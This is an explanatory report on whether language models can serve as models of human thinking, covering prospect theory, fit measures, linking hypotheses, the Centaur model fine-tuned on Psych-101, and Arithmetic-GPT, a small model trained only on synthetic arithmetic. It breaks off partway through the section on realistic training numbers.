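# Language models as models of human thinking, and the case for controlling their training data

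## What a cognitive model is and how a language model could be one

Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, remember, reason and decide, and they often state their theories as cognitive models. A cognitive model is a set of equations or a computer program that takes in what a person faces in a task and predicts what the person will do, usually based on a proposed mental process. A theory in this form makes predictions that an experiment can contradict, which a vaguely worded theory often does not.

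In recent years some cognitive scientists have proposed using language models as cognitive models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a sequence, usually text. These systems often choose, judge and err as people do, although engineers did not design them to imitate the mind.

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about human thinking from that resemblance. Some adapt large general-purpose language models to human data. Centaur, for example, was trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Others argue that nobody can say why a model resembles people without knowing its training data, so they train small models on data they wrote or selected, including one model trained only on arithmetic. A third group holds that neither kind of model explains how people think.

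### Prospect theory, a model of choice

Suppose someone must choose between 4 points with a probability of 80% (and otherwise nothing) and 3 points for certain. The simplest model of this choice is expected value, which multiplies each payoff x by its probability p and adds up the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

The gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the sure option has 3.0, so a person who maximised expected value would gamble. Real people tend to avoid gambles like this one. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, criticised the standard economic account of risky choice as a description of what people do, and offered prospect theory instead. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, later revised it. The theory replaces both the payoff and the probability with distorted versions. A value function v takes the place of the payoff:

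v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

With α and β below 1, each extra point adds a little less than the one before. With λ above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. A weighting function w takes the place of the probability:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should, and moderate and large ones for less. A gamble with a single prize is then worth w(p) × v(x). (For several prizes the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities, a complication that makes no difference here.)

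Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median curvature was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. The median γ was 0.61 for gains, and its counterpart for losses was 0.69.

With those numbers, the 3 sure points are worth 3^0.88, or about 2.63. The 4 points are worth about 3.39, but their 80% probability is weighted as about 0.61, so the gamble is worth about 2.06. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people will choose the sure points, while expected value predicts that they will choose the gamble. The weighting function reverses the preference, because with the curvature alone the gamble would still be worth more, 2.71 to 2.63.

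This account also predicts a very different kind of choice. The same weighting function turns a 5% probability into about 13%, so people should tend to overpay for long shots, and the students did. Their median price for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, nearly three times its expected value. The formulas with the median parameters fit this loosely, giving only about $10. The fit is closer for a 75% chance of $100, where the formulas give about $53 and the median student said $52.

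### What a model can take in

Prospect theory can be applied to a choice only after someone has described the choice in numbers, such as 4, 0.8 and 3. Tversky and Kahneman divided choosing into a framing phase, in which the person forms a picture of the options, and a valuation phase, in which the person weighs them. Their equations cover only valuation, and they wrote that no formal theory of framing was available. This gap matters because people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains rather than losses.

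In most earlier cognitive models, the researcher decides which features of a task matter, codes them as a few numbers or symbols, and gives the model only those. Frank and Goodman's *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* (2025) singles out one property of current AI models as new: they are "stimulus computable", meaning they can operate over stimuli similar to those people experience. A language model can process the instructions and the gamble in the same words the participants read.

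A dispute about vision illustrates the benefit of a model that can process the same stimuli as people. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) recounts a long argument over whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a brain region best known for its role in memory, to find the odd one out in a set of pictures. Some researchers said that people need it when the pictures are complex, and others found no such pattern. Bonnen and colleagues then ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through a vision network. People needed the region only when the network's output was not enough to pick out the odd picture. The disagreement had lasted because researchers relied on the word "complex", which they had applied to both kinds of pictures, and had not run the pictures through a model.

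A language model can be given the same task as a person only as far as the task is in words. To test language models on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns, Webb and colleagues first had to rewrite every shape as digits. The digit version arguably kept the puzzle's logic, but it no longer required seeing the pattern in a picture.

### Three uses that are easy to confuse

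Researchers can also give a language model the original text of an experiment and record its answer as if it were a participant's. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that the same answer can then support three different kinds of conclusion. His examples include GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which rated "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people make the same mistake.

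A researcher may want to know about GPT-3 itself, and conclude that it commits the fallacy. Ong calls such work "GPT-ology" and includes in it the studies in which chatbots filled in empathy scales or the World Values Survey. The conclusion is about a product, and may no longer hold after the company updates it.

A researcher may also treat GPT-3 as a model of human cognition, and ask whether learning from the statistics of text is enough to produce the error people make on the Linda problem. The conclusion is then about what people's abilities or biases require. Ong notes that a model's success is more informative than its failure. Success shows that the model's training and design are sufficient for the ability, but failure shows little, because a newer model with the same supposed handicap may later succeed. Even success is weaker evidence if the training text contained the Linda problem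 along with people's answers to it, as it may have.

The third use, "silicon sampling", gets the most attention outside psychology. Researchers give a model the backstories of various kinds of people and collect its answers in place of survey responses, for instance to predict how groups will vote. For this use, the answers need to be accurate for the group in question. It is unclear whether a model's answers behave like draws from a population of individuals or more like a population average, and the two possibilities require different study designs.

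This report covers only the use of language models as models of human cognition. A good silicon sample, a set of model-generated answers that stand in for those of human survey respondents, could be useful to a pollster even if it didn't help explain how respondents make up their minds.

### Training a language model and getting a prediction from it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A program goes through the training corpus, which is all the text the model learns from, in short pieces called tokens. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text.

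Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human preferences. The usual technique for training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a second model to people's ratings of outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that people would rate highly (Lin, 2025, *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*). Fine-tuning is a more general term for training a pretrained model further on a smaller, specific dataset. A cognitive scientist might fine-tune a model on the choices people made in experiments.

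Each of these training stages can make a model more like people, for a different reason. People wrote most of the pretraining text, raters shaped how the assistant responds, and fine-tuning on data from experiments fits the model directly to human behaviour. Lin therefore advises researchers to compare base models with their post-trained versions.

There are two common ways to get a prediction of human choice from such a model. The direct way is to write the choice as text, stop before the answer, and look up the probability the model gives to each option. If "the gamble" gets 0.3 and "the sure points" gets 0.6, with the rest spread over irrelevant continuations, the prediction is that one person in three (0.3 / 0.9) will gamble.

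The indirect way disregards the model's answer. As text passes through the network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers take the embedding of each choice problem, usually from the final layer, and fit a logistic regression from it to what people chose:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)))

The z's are the numbers in the embedding. The researchers estimate b and the c's from human data and leave the language model unchanged. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, used this method on LLaMA, whose weights Meta had made available. They called it fine-tuning, although they fitted only the added layer.

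### Measuring the fit

A model that assigns probabilities to choices is usually scored by its negative log-likelihood. For a single choice, this is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and zero would mean the model was certain and correct.

Prospect theory produces values, so it needs a rule for turning them into probabilities. A common rule puts the difference in value through the same S-shaped function as the regression above. In the worked choice the difference is 2.63 − 2.06 = 0.57, and with the rule's sensitivity set to 1, the model gives the sure option a probability of 0.64 and the gamble 0.36. The choice adds 0.45 to the score if the person takes the sure points and 1.02 if they gamble. Researchers average these scores over thousands of choices. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. An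 average of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice people made.

One of Binz and Schulz's datasets came from a task in which 60 people learned about two options by trying them, making 67,200 choices in all. LLaMA's own probabilities scored about 0.69 per choice, which is as good as guessing. The regression on its embeddings scored about 0.39 on choices not used to fit it, and a specialised psychological model of the task scored about 0.43. These scores mean that the regression typically gave a probability of about 0.68 to the option a person chose, compared with 0.65 for the psychological model. Over tens of thousands of choices, the difference adds up to a clear advantage for the regression, but the two models' predictions of any single choice are about equally uncertain.

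The other common measure is variance explained, or R², the share of the variation in human choices that a model's predictions account for. It suits data in which many people faced the same problem and the thing to predict is how many took each option. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, compared several predictors on choices13k, a dataset with more than 13,000 problems about gambles:

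| Source of the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, probability of each answer | 14.2% |
| Random, untrained small network, regression on embeddings | 21.0% |
| Expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Llama 3, regression on embeddings of the text | 66.2% |
| Neural network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% |

The random network had learned nothing, yet a regression on its embeddings accounted for a fifth of the variation, more than Llama 3's own answers did. Any score of this kind therefore partly reflects the regression itself, which is fitted to human choices and can combine many numbers.

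No model should reach 100%, because people are inconsistent. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman had students price six of their gambles again in separate sessions, and the correlation across students between prices for the same gamble averaged only 0.55. If each price is a stable preference plus independent noise, even a perfect model of the preferences would explain only about 55% of the differences between students in a given session. Averaging over many people cancels much of the noise, so the ceiling for a dataset like choices13k is higher.

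Zhu and colleagues used the network trained directly on human choices to estimate the most that any model could explain. By that estimate, Llama 3's 66.2% should be compared with a maximum of 82.7%. The estimate is rough, though. On one set of choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, the regression on Llama 3's embeddings explained 66.5% and the directly trained network 60.6%, which could not happen if the network's score were the true limit.

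### Linking hypotheses

Llama 3 appears in that table twice, once near the bottom of the range and once near the top. The two rows differ in their linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects something measured in a model to something measured in people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common kinds of linking hypothesis.

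Some methods of comparing a language model with people use the similarity between the model's embeddings. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and a researcher can test whether a model shows the same effect by assuming that more similar embeddings correspond to longer response times. Studies of reading mostly use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next word, and assume that people slow down at improbable words. This works fairly well, but larger models, which are better at predicting text, do not always predict reading times better.

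Prompting needs the fewest assumptions, since the researcher gives the model the same question as the participants and compares the answers. But small changes in wording or layout can change the model's answer, and a general tendency to say yes can be mistaken for agreement with people. The newest approach uses the intermediate text that reasoning models write before answering, and treats longer text as a sign of greater mental effort. However, this text may misstate what produced the answer. In some cases, researchers could read the answer from the model's internal states before the reasoning had begun.

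Shah and colleagues warn that a strong fit under one of these assumptions may weaken or disappear under another. Any claim that a model resembles people therefore depends on a linking hypothesis as well as the model, and it is stronger when it holds under several such hypotheses.

### Marr's three levels

Even when a language model matches people on several measures, it can remain unclear what kind of resemblance this is. Cognitive scientists usually discuss this question using terms from David Marr, a British vision researcher. Marr held that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels, and a cash register illustrates the difference between them.

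The computational level describes what problem the cash register solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. The algorithmic level describes how the register represents prices and what steps it follows. It might store decimal digits and add them column by column, carrying where necessary, or do the same in binary. People usually mean this level when they ask for the mechanism of a mental ability. The implementational level describes the physical parts, which could be gears or a chip.

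If a decimal and a binary cash register always show the correct total, you can't tell them apart by their totals. But you can tell them apart by their errors. Suppose both have a fault that makes them skip every carry. The decimal machine still gets 51 + 32 right, because no column adds up to more than 9, but the binary machine shows 19. This is why psychologists study the mistakes people make and the time they take, and why a model that reproduces a human error pattern is more interesting than one that only gets the same answers right.

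A computational description of the choice between the gamble and the sure points might be that people try to pick the option worth more to them. An algorithmic description would have to specify whether they multiply anything or perhaps look first at the worst possible outcome. Prospect theory's equations predict the choice without establishing which process people use, and few people would report calculating 4 to the power of 0.88 when they choose. Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Shah and colleagues use Marr's terms to explain that a model can match people at the computational level by solving the same task while using quite different representations and search strategies.

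## The case for general language models as stand-ins for people

The current case for treating a general language model as a cognitive model began with Binz and Schulz's 2023 experiments. They fitted a regression on LLaMA's embeddings, which predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models did, both when people learned about the options by trying them and when the gambles were described in full. On the described gambles, its total prediction error was only about 3% lower than that of BEAST, the specialised model.

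The fitted model also reproduced people's tendency to try the less familiar of two options more often when they have many choices left. People do this because they then have longer to benefit from what they learn. LLaMA's own choices did not show this tendency.

Binz and Schulz then tested transfer to a third task. They fitted one layer to both datasets together and used it to predict choices between a gamble described in numbers and an option presented as a list of past outcomes. People in that experiment gave too much weight to the described option. LLaMA treated the two kinds of option alike, but the fitted model favoured the described option, as people did. It scored about 0.52 per choice, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). However, the researchers tuned two settings on some of the new data, so this was not a pure test of transfer, and they did not compare the result with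 a specialised model.

They reasoned that a model fitted to enough tasks "should – in principle – generalize to any hold-out task". They concluded much less about people, only that the embeddings were rich enough to account for human decisions. Zhu and colleagues likewise called the work a proof of concept and noted that the mechanism behind the predictions remained unclear.

### The argument from generality

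Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) carried out the larger project in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They note that the same human mind picks a breakfast cereal, learns a skill from a few demonstrations and works on a cure for cancer, while most cognitive models cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, they write, "tells us nothing about how we learn, plan or explore". The psychologist Allen Newell argued in 1990 that only unified theories could bring order to psychology's growing stock of findings. Binz and colleagues see a single model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any domain as an important step towards such a theory.

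The argument for general models starts from how narrow specialised ones are. If one researcher fits a model to gambles and another fits a different model to memory tests, both may succeed, but neither model predicts what a person will do in a task that involves remembering earlier gambles. Adding more specialised models does not help unless someone also works out how to combine them. A language model can process any task that someone can put into words, and it has already learned in pretraining some of the everyday knowledge that participants bring to an experiment.

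This approach puts prediction before explanation. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which applies it to how programmers understand code, describes the trade as accepting a less interpretable model in return for better predictions that carry over to more tasks.

Supporters think an accurate predictor is useful even before anyone understands how it works. A psychologist could try an experiment on the model first, to find the design with the largest effect or estimate how many participants the experiment needs. The model can also show where a theory falls short, by predicting choices that the theory gets wrong. Binz and colleagues used their model this way to improve a theory of how people choose between products.

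### Psych-101

To train such a model, the researchers assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They looked for experiments that had public data on every trial and that they could turn into text without losing much information. They also tried to cover many areas, including gambling, memory, categorisation and planning. They wrote the transcripts by hand, keeping close to the original instructions. This kind of work has since become easier. In *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, a November 2026 interview from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Binz said that AI agents now make fewer mistakes than people when harmonising data from different experiments.

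Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. One of the published examples contains the same choice that illustrated prospect theory above, and the participant pressed the key for the sure points. In another, the participant sees a stream of letters and has to press one key if the current letter matches the one two steps back, and another key if it doesn't. Prospect theory can't take a stream of letters as input, but a single language model can learn from both experiments because both are written as text.

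Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the format also biases the dataset against experiments that cannot be expressed in language. They add that the current version concentrates on learning and decision-making, and that its participants come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

### Fine-tuning Llama

The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left all of these unchanged and added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices that sit alongside the existing ones. Normally, a layer multiplies its input X by a large matrix of weights W. With an adapter, the output becomes

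Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the new matrices and α sets how much they count. Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers. The researchers used adapters of rank 8, so L₁ would have 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ would have 8 rows and 8,000 columns. Together they hold 128,000 numbers, and training adjusts only those. Across the whole network, the adapters amounted to 0.15% of Llama's parameters.

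During training, the program processed complete transcripts but counted prediction errors only on the participants' responses. The adapters therefore learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, in which the model fits its training data more closely but predicts new data less well. The researchers called the result Centaur.

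The 0.15% comes to roughly 100 million adjustable numbers, compared with about half a dozen in prospect theory. A model that flexible could fit its training data very well without learning anything general about people. The case for Centaur therefore depends on data not used to train it.

### Predicting new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were missing from Psych-101. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods per response, so lower is better:

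| Test | Centaur | Llama, not fine-tuned | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Changed task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

For new participants, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the response the person made. The 14 specialised models assigned it about 0.57, and Llama about 0.56. Fine-tuning improved the predictions in every experiment, and Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one. The exception was a task about judging grammar, according to the full results in the preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Centaur* (2024). Other versions of Llama, fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions or reasoning, predicted people no better than the base model did, so the improvement came from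 the human data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

It is less clear how much of Centaur's lead over the specialised models comes from a better account of thinking. Before each prediction, Centaur receives everything the participant has done so far in the session. If someone has taken the sure option ten times in a row, Centaur can use that pattern to predict the next choice. Prospect theory evaluates each gamble separately, and the researchers gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, so prospect theory could not adjust to each person's taste for risk.

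This made a large difference in at least two datasets. On choices13k, Centaur scored about 0.43, while prospect theory scored about 0.66, barely better than guessing. Centaur also exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, which should be impossible for a model that handles each problem separately. When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling. They found the same for a set of choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones.

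A supporter could fairly answer that people have habits, and that a good model of a person should use them. The check may also understate Centaur's performance, since Centaur learned from whole sessions. But a specialised model fitted to each participant's earlier choices would have been a stronger baseline. Researchers don't have this comparison for most of Psych-101, because the ceiling is hard to estimate when each choice depends on earlier ones.

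### Predicting new tasks

Supporting the argument from generality takes more than testing a model on new participants in familiar experiments. The mildest of the harder tests changed only the story around a task called the "two-step task". In this task, a participant picks one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien there for treasure. Each spaceship usually flies to the same planet but sometimes ends up at the other. Suppose an unusual flight leads to treasure. A person who simply repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same spaceship again. Psychologists call this model-free learning. A person who thinks about the routes will switch to the other spaceship, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. This is called model-based learning.

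Psych-101 included the spaceship version of the task but not a later version with magic carpets. Centaur predicted choices in the carpet version better than either Llama or a specialised model that combines both kinds of learning. Its predictions therefore do not depend on the word "spaceship". But the underlying task was the same, so this test provides little evidence about how well Centaur would predict choices in an unfamiliar task.

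The next test changed the task. Psych-101 includes several experiments in which people learn about two options by trying them, and some with more than three options, but none with exactly three. On a three-option experiment called Maggie's farm, Centaur scored 0.42. The specialised model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Binz and colleagues had estimated the specialised model's parameters on the most similar experiment in Psych-101, which had two options, and carried them over unchanged. That is a reasonable way to measure transfer, which was their interest. But a psychologist testing the theory behind the specialised model would first fit the model to the new task, and the comparison doesn't show how well it would then do.

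To test Centaur on an entirely new domain, the researchers used an experiment on logical reasoning with items based on the Law School Admission Test. They had deliberately kept such studies out of Psych-101. Centaur again improved on Llama, but its score was low. The preprint by Binz and colleagues reports 0.18 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.05 for Llama. The researchers tested no specialised model because they saw no sensible way to carry one over from unrelated tasks. Although the domain was new to the fine-tuning, Llama's pretraining data may well have included logic puzzles of this kind.

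Binz and colleagues added six experiments, on topics such as moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored better than Llama on all six, though the difference on a long sequential decision task could have been due to chance. Together these results are good evidence that fine-tuning on some experiments improves predictions in others. They do not show what Centaur uses to make its predictions. Other researchers have since tested it for shortcuts and compared it with much smaller models.

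### Simulated participants

In all of these tests, Centaur could build on a real person's earlier choices. In a stricter test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur go through whole experiments alone, adding each of its own choices to the transcript before making the next one. Small errors can then accumulate, and the model can't just continue a real person's pattern.

In the two-option learning task, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. The researchers reported the two as statistically equivalent, using a margin of 3 points either way. That margin is wider than the standard deviation of human scores, which was 2.90, so even averages a full standard deviation apart could have fallen within it. Centaur could also have earned a similar total in a different way from people. It is more informative that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did, which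 many language models fail to do.

In the two-step task, some people learn in a purely model-free way, some in a purely model-based way, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs showed the same variety. Ong asks whether a language model's answers resemble draws from a population or the population's average. On this task at least, Centaur's runs resembled draws from a population.

Psychologists would learn little about people from a model that could predict any sequence of actions equally well. To check whether Centaur was such a model, Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in four economic games. The agent's moves were statistically matched to the human ones. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%, so it is evidently not an all-purpose predictor. The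 original participants had also struggled with the artificial agent. However, almost any model fine-tuned on ten million human choices might do better with human moves, whatever process it used, so the result doesn't distinguish between accounts of how Centaur works.

### Response times and brain activity

Centaur learned only from choices, and a match with some other human measure would be harder to put down to fitting. Binz and colleagues looked first at response times. They relied on Hick's law, which links slower responses to greater uncertainty, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of a model's predicted probabilities:

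H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Across nearly 4 million responses, an analysis based on Centaur's entropies explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'. These percentages include the effect of standing differences in speed, which the analysis fitted separately, so the gaps between the models are more informative than the percentages themselves.

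The researchers then used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, with cover stories that were not in Psych-101. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression from the model's internal activity to the scan data and tested it on a held-out part of the scan. Centaur's internal activity predicted the held-out data better than Llama's at every layer they examined, and both predicted it better than a conventional cognitive model did.

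The best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. As Binz and colleagues point out, this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. A model that predicts which button someone will press will also predict some of the brain activity involved in pressing it, even if it reaches the prediction in a completely different way than the person does. Centaur also had the advantage in regions associated with reward, such as the nucleus accumbens. That is harder to explain by button presses alone, but reward signals also depend on choices and their outcomes, which were in the transcript.

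A second set of scans came from five people reading short sentences. For these scans, fine-tuning raised the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by only 0.007, and the gain was not statistically significant at any single layer. The published article presents this test mainly as a check that fine-tuning had not damaged Llama's existing match with brain activity, and the result supports that more modest conclusion.

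### What the authors claim

Binz and colleagues made their boldest claim in their October 2024 preprint, where they called Centaur "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition" and expected it to have "a disruptive impact on the cognitive sciences". They supported this with a list of twelve criteria for a theory of cognition, which goes back to Newell. By their own assessment, Centaur met nine, partly met one (a sense of self) and failed two, because it makes no claims about how human abilities arise through childhood development or evolution.

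Several of the nine criteria are easier to meet than they sound. Centaur counts as using vast knowledge because Llama does. It counts as operating in real time because it can simulate a typical session of the two-step task in about 30 minutes, compared with about 20 for a person. Any large language model that runs fast enough would meet both criteria, whether or not it thought like a person.

In the *Nature* article of July 2025, Binz and colleagues no longer call Centaur a candidate for a unified model, and they do not mention the twelve criteria in the discussion section. They conclude instead that it is possible to discover models that "capture human behaviour across a wide range of domains", and that such models could guide the development of theories. Binz and Schulz had made a similar change to their 2023 paper. In the preprint, they wrote that language models could become "generalist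 cognitive models", but in the 2024 conference version they wrote about research directions "toward building more general cognitive models".

Both versions of the Centaur paper describe Centaur as a foundation model of human cognition that can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. The model will produce a prediction for any such experiment, but the evidence that the prediction will be good covers only Psych-101 and about ten experiments outside it. Binz went further in *AI That Thinks Like Us*, an announcement from Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where he and Schulz worked. He spoke of predicting behaviour "in any situation described in natural language – like a virtual laboratory". The published tests cover controlled experiments in which people follow written instructions and choose from a few options, unlike most everyday situations.

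Both versions of the Centaur paper end by saying that the next step is to translate the model into a unified theory of cognition. The authors do not claim that Centaur is itself a theory. They also want to add information about participants, such as age and personality, so that a model can capture how individuals differ, and they have begun a larger dataset, Psych-201.

Other groups have taken up the approach. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) credits Centaur with establishing it, and lists successors that learn from social surveys, behavioural science literature and social media as well as experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses individual differences by training a model to predict a person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. This demands more generality than the original tests measured, because a model could predict thousands of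 people well in each of 160 experiments without capturing anything that stays the same about a person from one experiment to the next.

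## The case for building the training data: a small model taught only arithmetic

Centaur predicts human choices in many tasks, but nobody can say exactly where its resemblance to people came from. Part of it came from the ten million choices in Psych-101, and the rest came from Llama, whose training text Meta has not released. Zhu and colleagues think withholding training data "makes crucial scientific inference practically impossible". They first argued this in a 2024 preprint and published a revised version at a machine learning conference in 2025.

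Their alternative is to write the training data themselves. They trained a small language model only on arithmetic, then tested how well its embeddings predicted people's choices about money. The training data contained no English sentences, and so no psychology papers, but on three of four datasets the model's embeddings predicted new choices better than Llama 3's did.

### Four obstacles

Suppose a language model chooses 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4, as people tend to. Perhaps anything that learns about quantities from everyday examples comes to value them as people do. But the model might also have learned the preference from web pages about prospect theory, or from raters who liked cautious advice. Its answer would be the same in each case, but a psychologist would learn much about why people avoid the gamble only if the first explanation were correct.

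Zhu and colleagues give four reasons why such explanations are hard to tell apart. First, the models are trained on far more data than any person encounters. Second, an undisclosed corpus may contain the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Third, training on human preferences may add human-like behaviour that the model would not otherwise have had. Fourth, the leading models are enormous and their owners keep the details private, so outsiders can't easily study what happens inside them. Zhu and colleagues compare the danger to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

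A small model trained on data the researchers make themselves avoids three of these obstacles, because its corpus contains no experiments, no rater has shaped its answers, and the researchers can inspect everything. The amount of data is still a problem, since even a narrow skill may take the model more practice than a person gets. How much each obstacle distorts actual results is an empirical question.

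### A task that a rational agent would have to master

Researchers who write their own training data need a reason for what they include. Zhu and colleagues choose what they call a computationally equivalent task, one that requires the same calculation a rational person would use in the human task. A rational person choosing between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points would compare the expected values. Completing the equation 0.8*4-1*3= takes the same calculation. The answer, +0.2, is positive because the gamble has the higher expected value.

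The researchers start from rationality because a vast number of mental processes could fit the same human data. Assuming that people are at least trying to solve a definite problem narrows the search. Researchers can train a model from scratch on data they made or selected to test a hypothesis about human thinking, an approach that can be called targeted pretraining.

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), by Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues including Griffiths, set a precedent for building the training data. They pretrained a network on artificial choices generated by a psychological theory, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of human data. The network therefore began with the theory's assumptions about people, which arithmetic equations do not contain.

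The same reasoning covers intertemporal choice, in which people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The rational calculation here is the present value, which shrinks each payoff x according to its delay t:

PV = d^(t₁) × x₁ + d^(t₂) × x₂ + …

The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each unit of waiting. One problem in the paper offers a choice between $80 after 30 days and $13 immediately. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the $80 has a present value of about $59, so a rational person with that factor would wait.

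Someone who discounts in this way never changes their mind just because time passes. Suppose the choice is between $100 today and $120 in a week. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the $120 is worth about $112 now, so waiting is better. If both payments move 30 days further away, both values shrink by the same proportion and waiting is still better.

Real people are less consistent, and psychologists often describe them with hyperbolic discounting:

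PV = x / (1 + kt)

With k at 0.05 per day, $120 in a week is worth about $89 today, so the person takes the $100 now. If both payments are moved 30 days later, the $100 is worth $40 today and the $120 about $42, so the person prefers to wait. The first week of waiting reduces a payment's value much more than the fifth does, which is why people can plan to be patient next month and still take the money today.

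Zhu and colleagues propose that a language model trained to calculate expected values with realistic numbers might make choices like these. They also conclude, more boldly, that people's departures from rational choice could come mainly from errors in the calculation. Prospect theory describes such departures but does not explain why they occur.

### One million equations

The model, Arithmetic-GPT, has the same general design as much larger language models but only about 10 million parameters, while the version of Llama 3 it was compared with has 70 billion. Arithmetic-GPT can take in at most 26 tokens at once, from a vocabulary of 320, mostly numbers and arithmetic signs. Its embeddings are 320 numbers long. All the work on the synthetic data ran on a single consumer graphics card.

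Zhu and colleagues generated a million equations, such as these:

- 0.5*100=+50
- 0.8*1+0.8^2*10=+7.2
- 30*0.79-261*0.83=-192.93

The first gives the expected value of a 50% chance of 100. The second gives the present value of receiving 1 after one period and 10 after two, at a discount factor of 0.8. The third compares two gambles. Probabilities ran from 0 to 1 and payoffs from 0 to 300, to cover the range in the human experiments. The program also replaced 10% of the probabilities with a marker for "unknown", because some experiments had not told participants the odds.

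The network learned to predict the next token, as it would with text. Unlike ordinary text, which has many reasonable continuations, a correct equation has just one after the equals sign, so the network can predict it reliably only by learning to calculate.

### Numbers as they occur in life

The researchers wanted to know whether it matters which numbers the model practises on. For their "ecological" dataset, they drew probabilities and payoffs from distributions meant to match everyday life. These distributions came largely from *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006), a paper on a theory of choice.

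For money, Stewart and colleagues used a year of transactions at a large British bank. Small amounts were far more common than large ones, and the frequencies roughly followed a power law, in which frequency is proportional to the amount raised to a negative power. The best-fitting exponent was −0.93 for money coming in and −0.96 for money going out. Arithmetic-GPT's payoffs follow a power law with an exponent of −0.945, midway between the two, so a payoff of about 10 appears nearly nine times as often as one of about 100.

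Probabilities are harder to observe, so the same researchers counted the phrases people use to describe them. They took 71 English phrases for likelihood, asked 40 people what number each one suggested, and looked up how often the phrases occur in a 100-million-word collection of British English. Phrases for extreme probabilities were the most common. The researchers estimated that "never" describes a probability about 38,600 times in the collection, compared with nine times for "fifty-fifty chance".

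Zhu and colleagues model the frequencies of such phrases with a Beta(0.27, 0.27) distribution, which is U-shaped. About 60% of the probabilities drawn from it lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% if every probability were equally common. These probabilities are "realistic" only by proxy, because nobody recorded the odds that people face, and people also use such phrases when they aren't weighing a gamble, as in "I never eat fish."

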